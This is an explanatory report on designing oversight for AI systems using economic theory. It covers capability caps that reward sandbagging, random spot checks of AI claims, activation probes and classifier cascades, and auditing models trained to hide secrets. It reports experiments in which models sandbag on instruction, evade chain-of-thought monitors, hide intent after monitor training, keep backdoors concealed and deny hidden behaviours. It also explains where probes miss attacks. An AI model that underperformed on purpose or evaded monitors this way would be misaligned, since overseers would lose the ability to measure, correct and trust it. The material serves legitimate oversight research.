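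The remedy is to prohibit any action outside the plan for the type the AI reports. A ban on exploits takes nothing away from a model that truthfully reports being weak, since it couldn't have written one. But the overseer must be able to recognise an exploit and block it in time.

### When underperformance pays

Bergemann and colleagues analyse sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, in the setting of the running example, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the AI wants the action θ + b. The AI now takes the action itself, and a model of capability c can take any action up to c. The overseer sees neither θ nor c, but it can cap the action, for example with a spending limit, based on the model's test result. The bias b is a known function of capability.

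If the overseer knew b, and b were at most 1/2, it would set the cap at 1 − b. The cap affects the AI's action only when θ is above the cap minus b. The AI's action in all those states is the cap, so the cap should equal the average of θ over them, and only 1 − b satisfies this condition. The overseer therefore sets a lower cap for a more biased AI.

A model can imitate less capable models but not more capable ones, so it will deliberately underperform whenever a lower score brings a looser cap. The overseer can prevent this only if the cap never tightens as measured capability rises.

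Take two equally likely models, one with c = 0.9 and the other with c = 1. One is unbiased and needs no cap. The other has b = 0.5, so its ideal cap is 0.5, which leaves it no discretion at all. The overseer's expected loss depends on which model is biased:

| Overseer's rule | Less able model is biased | Abler model is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Knows each model's type and sets its ideal cap | 0.042 | 0.042 |
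| Sets the ideal cap for the type the test score indicates | 0.042 | 0.071 |
| Sets one cap of about 0.65 for both | 0.054 | 0.054 |

If the less capable model is the biased one, the test works as well as the overseer could want. The biased model would benefit from the freedom given to the more capable one but can't pass the harder test, and the unbiased model has no reason to fail it. If the more capable model is biased, it fails on purpose and gets the cap meant for the less capable, unbiased model. The overseer would then do better to ignore the score and apply the same cap to every model.

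Bergemann and colleagues prove the general result for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias never rises with capability, evaluations let the designer do as well as if the designer knew every model's type. If bias never falls with capability, no schedule of caps based on scores beats a single cap, so eliciting capability is useless. When models of intermediate capability are the most biased, the best schedule gives a range of them the same cap and loosens it for models whose scores show they are more capable.

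AI companies' safety policies generally require stronger safeguards for models with higher measured capabilities. Where these safeguards restrict a model in ways it would rather avoid, the model has an incentive to sandbag. But many of the safeguards are meant to prevent misuse by people, and a model may not mind those. It is also hard to know which column of the table applies, because the overseer must know how bias varies with capability. The overseer would normally learn this by testing models, but their behaviour in tests is what is in doubt.

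The overseer in this example can use only caps. The paper's more general conditions imply that a sufficiently large bonus for a high score would deter sandbagging even when more capable models are more biased, because less capable models can't earn the bonus. As with the auctions, this works only if the overseer can offer something the AI values enough.

### Sandbagging by real models

Sandbagging differs from ordinary failure and from refusing on safety grounds because the model has an ability and hides it in some contexts. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes underperformance that developers induce to study it from underperformance caused by a model's own learned objectives. Most controlled experiments use the induced kind, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of what models are inclined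 to do.

Models can imitate weaker ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were tested on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then told to aim for a chosen accuracy. Models with stronger reasoning and better instruction-following were more susceptible to sandbagging. The ability to hide a capability therefore seems to grow with the capabilities an overseer wants to measure.

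OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sandbag (deliberately underperform) on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor searched their chains of thought for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, the monitor caught nearly all the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately missed, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a software benchmark, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. Merely mentioning the monitor didn't make Astra hide its sandbagging, although in a separate hacking test a similar warning led it to write less reasoning. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

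This weakens the common safeguard of reading a model's transcripts for signs of sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging or refusals. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, says the company thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. The commentary expresses doubt that this will last, and the Astra results support that doubt, at least for a model instructed to hide.

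Evidence that models sandbag on their own initiative is weaker. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of knowledge. But some experiments give the model a reason to underperform and also tell it to do so. In *Propensities Please* (2026), for instance, the prompt says that high scorers will lose abilities and that the model should therefore covertly underperform. A model might also answer wrongly because it guesses that the grader wants it to, which would be closer to flattery than scheming.

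To underperform only on tests, a model must also recognise them. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at a very high reasoning setting. Transformer, a news outlet covering AI, notes that Astra may recognise tests more often than this because it puts less of its reasoning into words. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used adversarial prompts to make models more aware of being tested and found that they underperformed more. On coding tasks, however, models wrote that they intended to underperform and then produced correct programs. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise didn't underperform on OpenAI's software benchmark even when told to, but Astra did, so this exception may not last.

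#### Detecting it and removing it

An overseer rarely knows a model's true ability, so it can't compare a test score with what the model should have achieved. It can instead borrow a method from neuropsychologists, who test whether patients are faking memory loss. A person guessing at random on four-option questions gets about a quarter of them right. Anyone who does significantly worse must know the answers and be avoiding them.

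*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small language models for this and found that, when told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one of those models, Llama-3-8B, chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26%. An overseer could look for such a pattern even without knowing the model's ability. However, a more capable model might not leave one, and Astra's 68.9% was far above chance.

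Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a more demanding test. A red team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers that performed worse unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models. Sandbaggers were hardest to spot when the red team had trained them to copy the outputs of a weaker model, as Bergemann and colleagues assume is possible.

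The blue team did a little better once it could train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved benign models too, so a higher score after training wasn't proof of sandbagging. This may not matter to an overseer who only wants to know what a model can do, because the policy response depends on the ability, whether or not the model was concealing it.

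This result may be too encouraging. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. The demonstrations also came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but an overseer testing the most capable model available may have no source of correct answers. The overseer could instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and needs no demonstrations. But Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that models can resist this too, by never making the attempts that would reveal the ability.

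## Checking part of a report

Most claims in an AI's report come without hard evidence, so the overseer has to check them itself, and it rarely has the resources to check them all. Suppose an AI makes 100 claims about code it has written, and the overseer has time to verify ten. If the AI knew which ten, it could say anything in the other 90. But if the overseer picks ten at random after receiving the report, every claim is equally likely to be checked. The AI may then do best by making only true claims, in which case the overseer can also rely on the 90 it doesn't check.

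### How often to check

Let g be the AI's gain from a lie that goes unnoticed, P its loss when the overseer catches the lie, and r the probability that the overseer checks any particular claim. If a check always exposes a lie, then lying earns the AI on average

(1 − r)g − rP.

Honesty earns it 0, so lying doesn't pay as long as

r ≥ g/(g + P).

When P is nine times g, the overseer must check at least 10% of claims, so ten checks are just enough for a report of 100 claims. When P equals g, the overseer must check at least half.

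Real inspections miss some lies. If a check exposes a lie with probability d, the minimum rate rises to g/(d(g + P)). If P is 9g, a reviewer who notices half of all lies must check 20% of claims, and one who notices fewer than a tenth can't deter lying even by checking everything. False alarms raise the rate further because they punish some true claims too. If the reviewer wrongly condemns a share f of the true claims it checks, the minimum becomes g/(d(g + P) − fP). For a reviewer who catches half the lies and condemns a tenth of the true claims, the minimum is about 24%.

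The penalty also has to grow with the number of lies. Suppose the overseer imposes a single penalty of 9g however many lies it finds, and cancels the gains only from those lies. An AI that lies in all 100 claims keeps the gains from 90 and loses 9g to the penalty, for a net gain of 81g. The overseer can prevent this by penalising each lie separately, or by imposing the single penalty and throwing out the whole report if it finds any lie.

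All this assumes that the overseer has committed to its inspection rate. If every report is honest, checks find nothing, and the overseer will be tempted to stop checking. An AI that expects this will start to lie. Suppose a check costs the overseer $20 and an undetected lie costs it $1,000. Without commitment, 2% of claims are false in equilibrium, because at that rate the expected loss from skipping a check equals the $20 saved. The overseer still checks at the rate g/(g + P), which leaves the AI indifferent between lying and honesty. A larger penalty would let the overseer check less often, but 2% of claims would still be false.

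### Are penalties for an AI free and unlimited?

According to the formula, an overseer could save almost all its inspection costs by making P enormous. In one application, where AIs report on one another, Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards for AI agents are free and unbounded, since raising them need not cost money.

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, show that there may be no best contract when rewards are unlimited. They study a customer who pays an AI provider according to the quality of its work and can reward the provider but not fine it. In one example, a job is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1 to do properly, and only an inspection costing 1 reveals whether the provider did so. If the customer inspects every job and pays 1 for good work, it gains nothing. If it inspects one job in ten and pays 10 for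 each inspected job that was done properly, it gains 0.9 per job on average. Inspecting one job in a thousand and paying 1,000 raises the average gain to 0.999. The customer can always do better by inspecting less and paying more, so no contract is best. In practice, the reward would eventually exceed any real budget, and even a slightly risk-averse provider would refuse such a contract.

Saig and colleagues avoid this with either of two restrictions: the customer can't commit to an inspection rate, or inspection can only reduce the provider's payment. Random inspection still saves money, but much less. In their numerical example, always inspecting after a good first impression costs 0.6 on average, on top of 6 in payments, for a total of 6.6. If inspection can only reduce payment, the best random policy inspects 62.5% of those cases and lowers the total to 6.375. If the customer can't commit,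 it inspects 52.5% and lowers the total to 6.315. Both savings are less than half the cost of always inspecting.

A developer can make the penalty for an AI in training as large as it likes, but the model learns only from penalties it receives. If the overseer checks one lie in a million, training may end before the model receives a single penalty. Many training algorithms also rescale rewards, so a penalty a thousand times larger needn't have a thousand times the effect. And the reward can respond only to what the evaluator can measure, so a penalty can change when or how visibly a model misbehaves without stopping the misbehaviour. Bergemann and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a monitor of a model's chain of thought taught the model to hide its intent while it continued to exploit the task. In another, adversarial training made a model with a planted backdoor better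 at recognising when to keep it hidden.

After deployment, a penalty deters an AI only if the AI expects it and cares about it. The overseer can shut the AI down, retrain it or restrict its access, but the AI can lose at most whatever it values about continuing as before, and the overseer loses the use of the system. With false alarms, a larger penalty also doesn't reduce the expected harm to an honest AI. For the reviewer above, who catches half the lies and condemns a tenth of the true claims, an honest AI's expected penalty per claim is 0.22g when P is 9g and approaches 0.25g as P grows. This is because mistaken punishments become more severe as they become rarer.

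A cautious overseer might therefore assume that P is zero and that an AI caught lying loses only what it hoped to gain. The formula then gives a rate of 1, so the overseer must check every claim that would get the AI something it wants. The overseer can still reduce the number of checks by setting things up so that few claims would do that.

### Which reports to check

Robert Townsend studied this problem in 1979 under the name costly state verification. In his model, a borrower knows how much revenue it has made, and the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. If the borrower reports enough revenue to cover its debt, the lender takes a fixed repayment and doesn't audit. If the borrower reports less, the lender audits. The repayment has to be the same for every unaudited report, because otherwise the borrower would always submit the one with the lowest repayment.

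The same reasoning works in the running example if the AI always wants the highest action it can get. The overseer announces a threshold t. It checks any claim that θ is above t, and acts on the claim if it is true. In all other cases, including when a claim turns out to be false, it takes the default action t/2, the average of the states below the threshold. If a check costs c, measured in the same units as the loss, the expected total is

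t³/12 + c(1 − t),

which is smallest at t = 2√c. For c = 0.04, the threshold is 0.4 and the default action is 0.2. The overseer checks 60% of reports and its total cost is 0.029, compared with 0.04 if it checks every report and 0.083 if it never checks. Low claims need no checks because the AI gains nothing by understating θ. Townsend also pointed out that random audits can be cheaper than certain ones, though they depend on the overseer having a real penalty to impose.

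Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman extended the idea in 2014 to several agents who all want the same thing, such as a job or a grant, when the principal can check claims at a cost but can't use payments or fines. Under the best rule, the principal names one agent as the favourite and sets a threshold. If every other agent's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the favourite wins without a check. Otherwise, the principal checks the agent whose claimed value minus checking cost is highest, and that agent wins if the claim is true.

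Suppose two AIs compete for a task. The value each would produce is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each check reduces the overseer's payoff by 0.08. The overseer gives the task to one AI, the favourite, unless the other claims more than 0.4, in which case it checks the higher claim. The overseer's average payoff, after subtracting the checks, is 0.608, compared with 0.587 if it always checks the higher claim and 0.5 if it assigns the task without asking. Neither AI can gain by exaggerating, because the favourite's claim doesn't affect whether it wins unchecked, and the overseer checks the winning claim in every other case.

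When the AIs are identical, the choice of favourite is arbitrary. When they differ only in how hard they are to check, the favourite should be the harder one to check, because letting it win unchecked saves the most effort. This could mean routinely trusting the less transparent system, which an overseer worried about rare but disastrous lies might not accept. The rule maximises average value and assumes that checks never err.

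### Which part of a claim to check

An AI's statement can help an overseer decide which part of a claim to check when the claim has several parts and the overseer can check only one. The statement adds little if the claim concerns a single quality that the overseer will check anyway. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analyse a speaker who wants a request accepted whatever the facts are, and a listener who can verify one of those facts. The speaker's only penalty for lying is rejection.

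Suppose an AI asks to deploy a software patch. The overseer wants to accept it if at least two of three properties hold: it passes the tests, it introduces no vulnerabilities, and it does not change other modules. All eight combinations are equally likely, and the overseer can check only one property.

If the overseer ignores the AI and accepts whenever the patch passes the tests, it makes two mistakes across the eight combinations. It accepts the patch that only passes the tests, and it rejects the patch that has only the other two properties. Suppose it instead asks the AI to name two properties that hold, checks one of them at random, and accepts the patch if that property holds. It then accepts every patch that deserves acceptance, but it also accepts each of the three patches with exactly one good property half the time. The expected number of mistakes is therefore 1.5, and the error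 rate falls from 25% to 18.75%.

No rule can do better. Take a good patch with only the first two properties, and two bad patches, one with only the first property and one with only the second. The AIs behind the bad patches can say whatever the good patch's AI says. If the overseer accepts the good patch after checking the first property, it would also accept the patch with only that property, and the same goes for the second. So the overseer either rejects the good patch or accepts one of the bad ones, and the probabilities of a mistake on these three patches must add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. There are three such trios, one for each patch with exactly two properties, and each patch with a single property belongs to two of them. The smallest total that satisfies all three constraints is 1.5, which the overseer reaches by making a mistake half the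 time on each single-property patch. Without randomising, the overseer can't get below two mistakes.

Random checks aren't always necessary. Suppose a patch has two scores, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the overseer wants to accept the patch if they add up to at least 1. If the overseer checks one fixed score and accepts when it is at least 1/2, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. If the AI can choose which score to show, and the overseer accepts when that score is at least 2/3, the error rate falls to a sixth, the lowest possible. If the overseer asks for both scores and checks one at random, the error rate is again a quarter.

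Some claims don't benefit from a single check. Suppose two log entries can each take one of three values and all nine combinations are equally likely. If the AI claims that the entries differ, checking one of the reported values at random reduces the error rate to a sixth. If it claims that they match, the overseer can do no better than reject every such claim, which gives an error rate of a third. A third is also the worst case for any claim with two aspects. If the claim is true with probability δ, rejecting everything gives an error rate of δ, and checking a random aspect gives at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is never more than a third.

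At least when there are two aspects, the overseer doesn't need to commit to the best rule in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the speaker has an optimal strategy that makes the listener want to follow the rule even after hearing the claim. But the overseer depends on the AI to say where to look, unless an opponent with its own reasons to expose an error can point to it.

### Deciding to check after a first look

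An overseer often has a cheap but unreliable indication of quality before it pays for a proper check. Saig and colleagues use this to design adaptive contracts, which specify when the customer will inspect further and what it will pay after each result. Their motivating problem is that a provider may secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer wants.

They used published data on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o to calculate the best contract for question-answering, assuming that a good answer is worth $2 to the customer. The customer first looks at the answer's length, which costs nothing. If the answer has at least 250 characters, the customer pays 3 cents without checking further. If it is shorter, the customer spends 30 cents to have a human compare it with a reference answer, and pays the provider 47 cents if the human prefers the provider's answer. The provider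 then does best by using GPT-4o. The customer keeps $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

GPT-4o writes short answers only 11% of the time, so inspection costs an average of 3.3 cents per answer. The provider receives about 5 cents, although running GPT-4o costs it less than half a cent. Economists call the difference rent. The customer has to pay this rent because the customer's evidence is noisy, and a smaller reward wouldn't make the better model worth using for the provider.

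The coding experiment shows how inspection costs trade off against rent. The provider chooses among six OpenAI models, and the customer wants GPT-5, which solves 65% of the problems. The customer runs two tests and may then run a second suite of eight. When tests are cheap, the best contract has the customer run the second suite if both initial tests pass, which happens 42% of the time with GPT-5. When tests cost more, the customer runs it only if both fail, which happens 12% of the time, and when tests are very expensive, the customer never runs it. A longer second suite costs more but generally reduces the provider's rent, because a weaker model is less likely to score as well by luck. At one assumed cost per test, three initial tests and a second suite of 17 minimised the customer's total cost.

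These results are calculated from benchmark data, and no provider has responded to the contracts. When Saig and colleagues resampled the questions, adapting helped in about 90% of cases, and the gain in those cases ranged from 1.5% to 21%. Their analysis also assumes that the provider can respond only by switching models, but a real provider could make its answers shorter or longer to suit the contract. Finding the best contract is NP-hard in general, though it becomes manageable when there are few models or when the two evaluations are independent.

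### Summaries aimed at the likely problem

An overseer can also inspect a simplified description of how an AI decides. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) consider a regulator who can't take in a lender's whole credit-scoring model. The regulator sees only the weights of a few variables in a linear regression that summarizes the model, and permits or forbids models on that basis. They study which variables the summary should cover.

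Many explanation tools choose the variables that account for most of the model's behaviour. Suppose a credit score is ten times an applicant's income plus a rating of their neighbourhood, where the two vary independently and by the same amount. Income then accounts for 99% of the variation in scores, so the one-variable summary that is most accurate on average reports only income. But the lender and the regulator may agree about income, while the regulator objects to the neighbourhood rating because it stands in for race. The regulator then needs a targeted summary that reports only the weight on the neighbourhood rating, even though that rating explains just 1% of the variation. A probe is also a targeted summary.

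Blattner and colleagues tested this on US credit-bureau data, using a scoring model built from more than 500 variables for over 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator imposed limits based on the average summary, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When the limits were based on a summary aimed at the disparity, the gap fell almost to zero, and the model still predicted risk well. Requiring the lender to use a model simple enough to be fully transparent reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse. Blattner and colleagues also prove that full transparency can be best only when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want.

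The targeted summary works because the regulator knows what kind of misalignment to look for, and because the regression weights come from the model itself. An overseer who doesn't know what an AI's hidden aims might be can't target a summary this way. If the AI wrote the summary, the overseer would also have to check that it was accurate.

### When every user decides whether to check

So far, a single overseer has paid for the checks and received the benefit. When many people use the same AI, each may leave the checking to others. Suppose 1,000 people use an AI, and each check costs the checker $1 but makes the AI more honest, which is worth a cent to every user. Each check is then worth $10 to the group but only a cent to the person paying for it, so nobody checks, although everyone would be better off if everyone did.

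Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how people settle into such habits through their own experience with an AI. Someone who gets acceptable answers often enough keeps delegating, and changes strategy only after noticing too many errors. Each person's choice may be sensible, but without communication or institutional safeguards the choices create a prisoner's dilemma that lowers shared standards of evidence. Hila calls the result "sociotechnical lock-in", by analogy with markets that stay with an inferior technology because everyone already uses it. To prevent this, Hila proposes shared standards and institutional norms that commit individual users to checking. The argument is theoretical, but learning this way has an obvious weakness, because a person who has stopped checking will notice only the errors that are evident without checking and will miss an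 AI's most successful lies.

Another option is to make checks cheaper, but this can change what the AI's provider chooses to publish. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) studies a sender who addresses many people at once, each of whom decides whether to pay to verify the message. When verification becomes cheaper, the sender's best public message becomes less informative. The sender does better with a vaguer message because one that moves opinion strongly prompts more people to check it, which reduces the sender's gain. This result concerns only the public message. People who check also learn from their checks and may still end up better informed.

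## Reading internals and reviewing outputs on a fixed budget

Spot checks work when a person can find out the truth without the AI's help. But an AI sometimes takes into account facts that leave no trace a person could check. A model's latent knowledge is information it uses in its computations but doesn't reveal in its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how an overseer could train a model to report this knowledge.

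### Why training on known answers may not be enough

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an AI that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. It contains a predictor, a model that takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage they would rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

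A natural remedy is to attach a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, they could put a weak AI in charge of the vault, since any tampering it attempted would be obvious.

Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that would both score perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and the developers can't train on those cases because they would label them wrongly. Labelling mistakes also make training favour the human simulator. If the labellers get 5 of 1,000 questions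 wrong, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 995.

Nobody knows which reporter would result from training. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any training strategy if they can describe a plausible model that would defeat it. That standard is demanding, and an overseer supervising today's models can reasonably ask how well imperfect methods do. But uncertainty about what training will produce can also affect any tool that learns from human labels, including probes.

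### Training and using a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of activations for each token at each layer. To train a probe for dangerous requests, a developer runs labelled examples of dangerous and harmless text through the model and saves the activations x from one layer. The developer then fits a weight to each activation so that the score

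σ(w · x + w₀)

is close to 1 for dangerous text and close to 0 for harmless text. Here w is the list of weights, w₀ is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The overseer flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Since a text has many tokens, the probe also needs a way to combine them. It can average their scores, take the highest, or learn which tokens deserve the most weight, as an attention probe does.

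McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Llama already computes its activations when it answers a user, so the probes needed about a millionth of the computation that some language-model monitors used.

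Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes conversation, the probes gave the high-stakes one the higher score more than 91% of the time. They did less well when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it, and with enough such examples, it outperformed the best monitor that relied on a prompt alone.

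Some of the probe's mistakes came from individual words. It flagged a question about using emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but not the same question without the word "emergency", and it could miss prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing strangers also scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, these probes may have learned what GPT-4o would call high-stakes, just as a human simulator learns what a person would believe. McKenzie and colleagues labelled some of the data by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. That agreement is reassuring here, but people can't check labels this way for facts they can't observe.

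### Reviewing what a probe flags

A probe that is too unreliable to base decisions on can still help human reviewers choose which outputs to inspect. In tiered review, the overseer checks every output with a signal that takes few resources, then uses more resource-intensive inspections on the outputs that the signal flags.

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and the overseer has enough human reviewers to check 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 contains 0.1 bad outputs on average. Now suppose a probe flags 90% of the bad outputs and 1% of the good ones, which comes to 90 bad outputs and 9,999 good ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are bad, but reviewers who check 1,000 of them at random will still find about nine bad outputs on average, roughly 90 times as many as they would by sampling from all outputs.

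| How the overseer selects outputs for review | Outputs selected | Bad outputs found in up to 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Probe catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,089 | 8.9 |
| Probe catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,099 | 9.9 |
| Probe catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,090 | 83 |
| First probe above, then a second model that keeps 90% of the bad outputs and 5% of the good ones | 581 | 81 |

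When bad outputs are rare, false alarms use up most of the reviews. Making the probe catch every bad output adds only one to the number of bad outputs found, while cutting its false alarms by a factor of ten adds 74. If the detection rates from McKenzie and colleagues' tests applied here (43% for the probe and 55% for the language-model monitor), 1,000 reviews would find 4.3 bad outputs with the probe and 5.5 with the monitor, which uses far more compute.

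The last row of the table shows a better use for an expensive model. The model reads only the 10,089 outputs that the probe flags, about 1% of the total, and removes most of the false alarms before a person sees them. This assumes that the probe and the model make unrelated mistakes. If the model also wrongly flags most of the harmless outputs that the probe does, many more false alarms will reach the person.

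The overseer learns little from tiered review about the outputs that nobody flags. In the last row, the overseer has 419 reviews left and could use them on a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If all 419 were fine, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 7,000 of the remaining outputs were bad. Even if the probe had missed all 100 bad outputs, the sample would have only about a 4% chance of including one. Random reviews can still deter an AI that has something to lose, but they are a poor way to find rare failures. The overseer could test the probe better by planting known bad outputs and counting how many the probe flags, though the planted outputs may not resemble real ones.

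### Cascades in practice

Engineers call such a sequence of classifiers, each using more compute than the last, a cascade. McKenzie and colleagues built one that used a language model to score the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the second stage, the cascade performed as well as that model alone but ran it on only 40% of conversations. Combining the probe with weaker models also helped, which suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes.

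However, half the conversations in these tests were high-stakes, so the median was a sensible place to look for doubtful cases. If only 100 of 1,000,000 outputs are bad, the output with the median score is almost certainly harmless, and the doubtful cases have much higher scores. An overseer looking for rare failures would have to place the band higher.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. The main difficulty was prompt length. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large collections of code.

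A probe that averaged the scores of all tokens missed 99% of these long attacks, because a few revealing tokens barely change the average. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none but wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, since a million tokens give many chances for an accidental high score. The researchers chose a compromise that averages the scores in every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

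Kramár and colleagues measure performance with a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their chosen probe had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when prompted to classify the same requests. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Another version of the probe had an error rate of 2.5%, although they claim at one point that it outperformed all the language models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests by rewriting them as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

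In the Google cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes those scoring between two thresholds to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The confidence intervals overlap for most of the settings the researchers compared, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

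In both studies, the probes looked for something that a careful reader could also find in the text. The studies show that probing activations can substitute for reading the text and takes fewer resources. An overseer worried about latent knowledge needs to know whether some safety-critical states are detectable only from a model's internals, and McKenzie and colleagues leave that question open.

### Do auditors with internal access find more?

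Researchers can test this by giving a model a secret and comparing auditors who can examine its activations with auditors who can't. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions written in an encoded string, and the third gave advice suited to the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret.

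The internal methods included the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words they make most likely, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret. During ordinary conversation, both kinds of information helped the auditor in most settings. The same information from the original models, before they had learned a secret, generally didn't help, so the useful signal came from the secret.

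When the auditor asked about the secret directly, controlling the text worked better than reading activations. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Another method has the model write the user's next message, because its training in secrecy mostly concerned what it says as the assistant. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time in the gender and encoded-instruction settings. Neither needs access to activations, but both need more control over the raw text than an ordinary chat window provides.

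Internal methods also improved on the plain transcript in those two settings, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using the secret, so the activations during a refusal often don't contain it. In the secret-word setting, almost no method worked on direct questions, partly because training had suppressed the English word. Prefilling did better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

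In an earlier draft of the paper, internal methods looked much more effective on the secret word. The researchers had trained the secret-word model almost entirely on conversations about its secret, which skewed its activations towards the secret. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, most of the internal methods' success disappeared. Other experiments with artificial secrets could have the same flaw.

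#### A larger comparison

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on many more models in *AuditBench*. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours, two teaching methods and two kinds of secrecy training gave 56 models.

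The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write about 25,000 tokens in each investigation and then made ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools worked only with text. One had the target model continue varied openings, written by a helper model, as raw text outside any conversation. This raised success to 58.0%. Prefilling with a helper model reached 51.6%. Without the helper, neither technique did better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent didn't use them well. The agent never tried raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

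The effect of internal tools depended on the target's training. With the weaker secrecy training, five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but hardly changed it on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which altered activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3% because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

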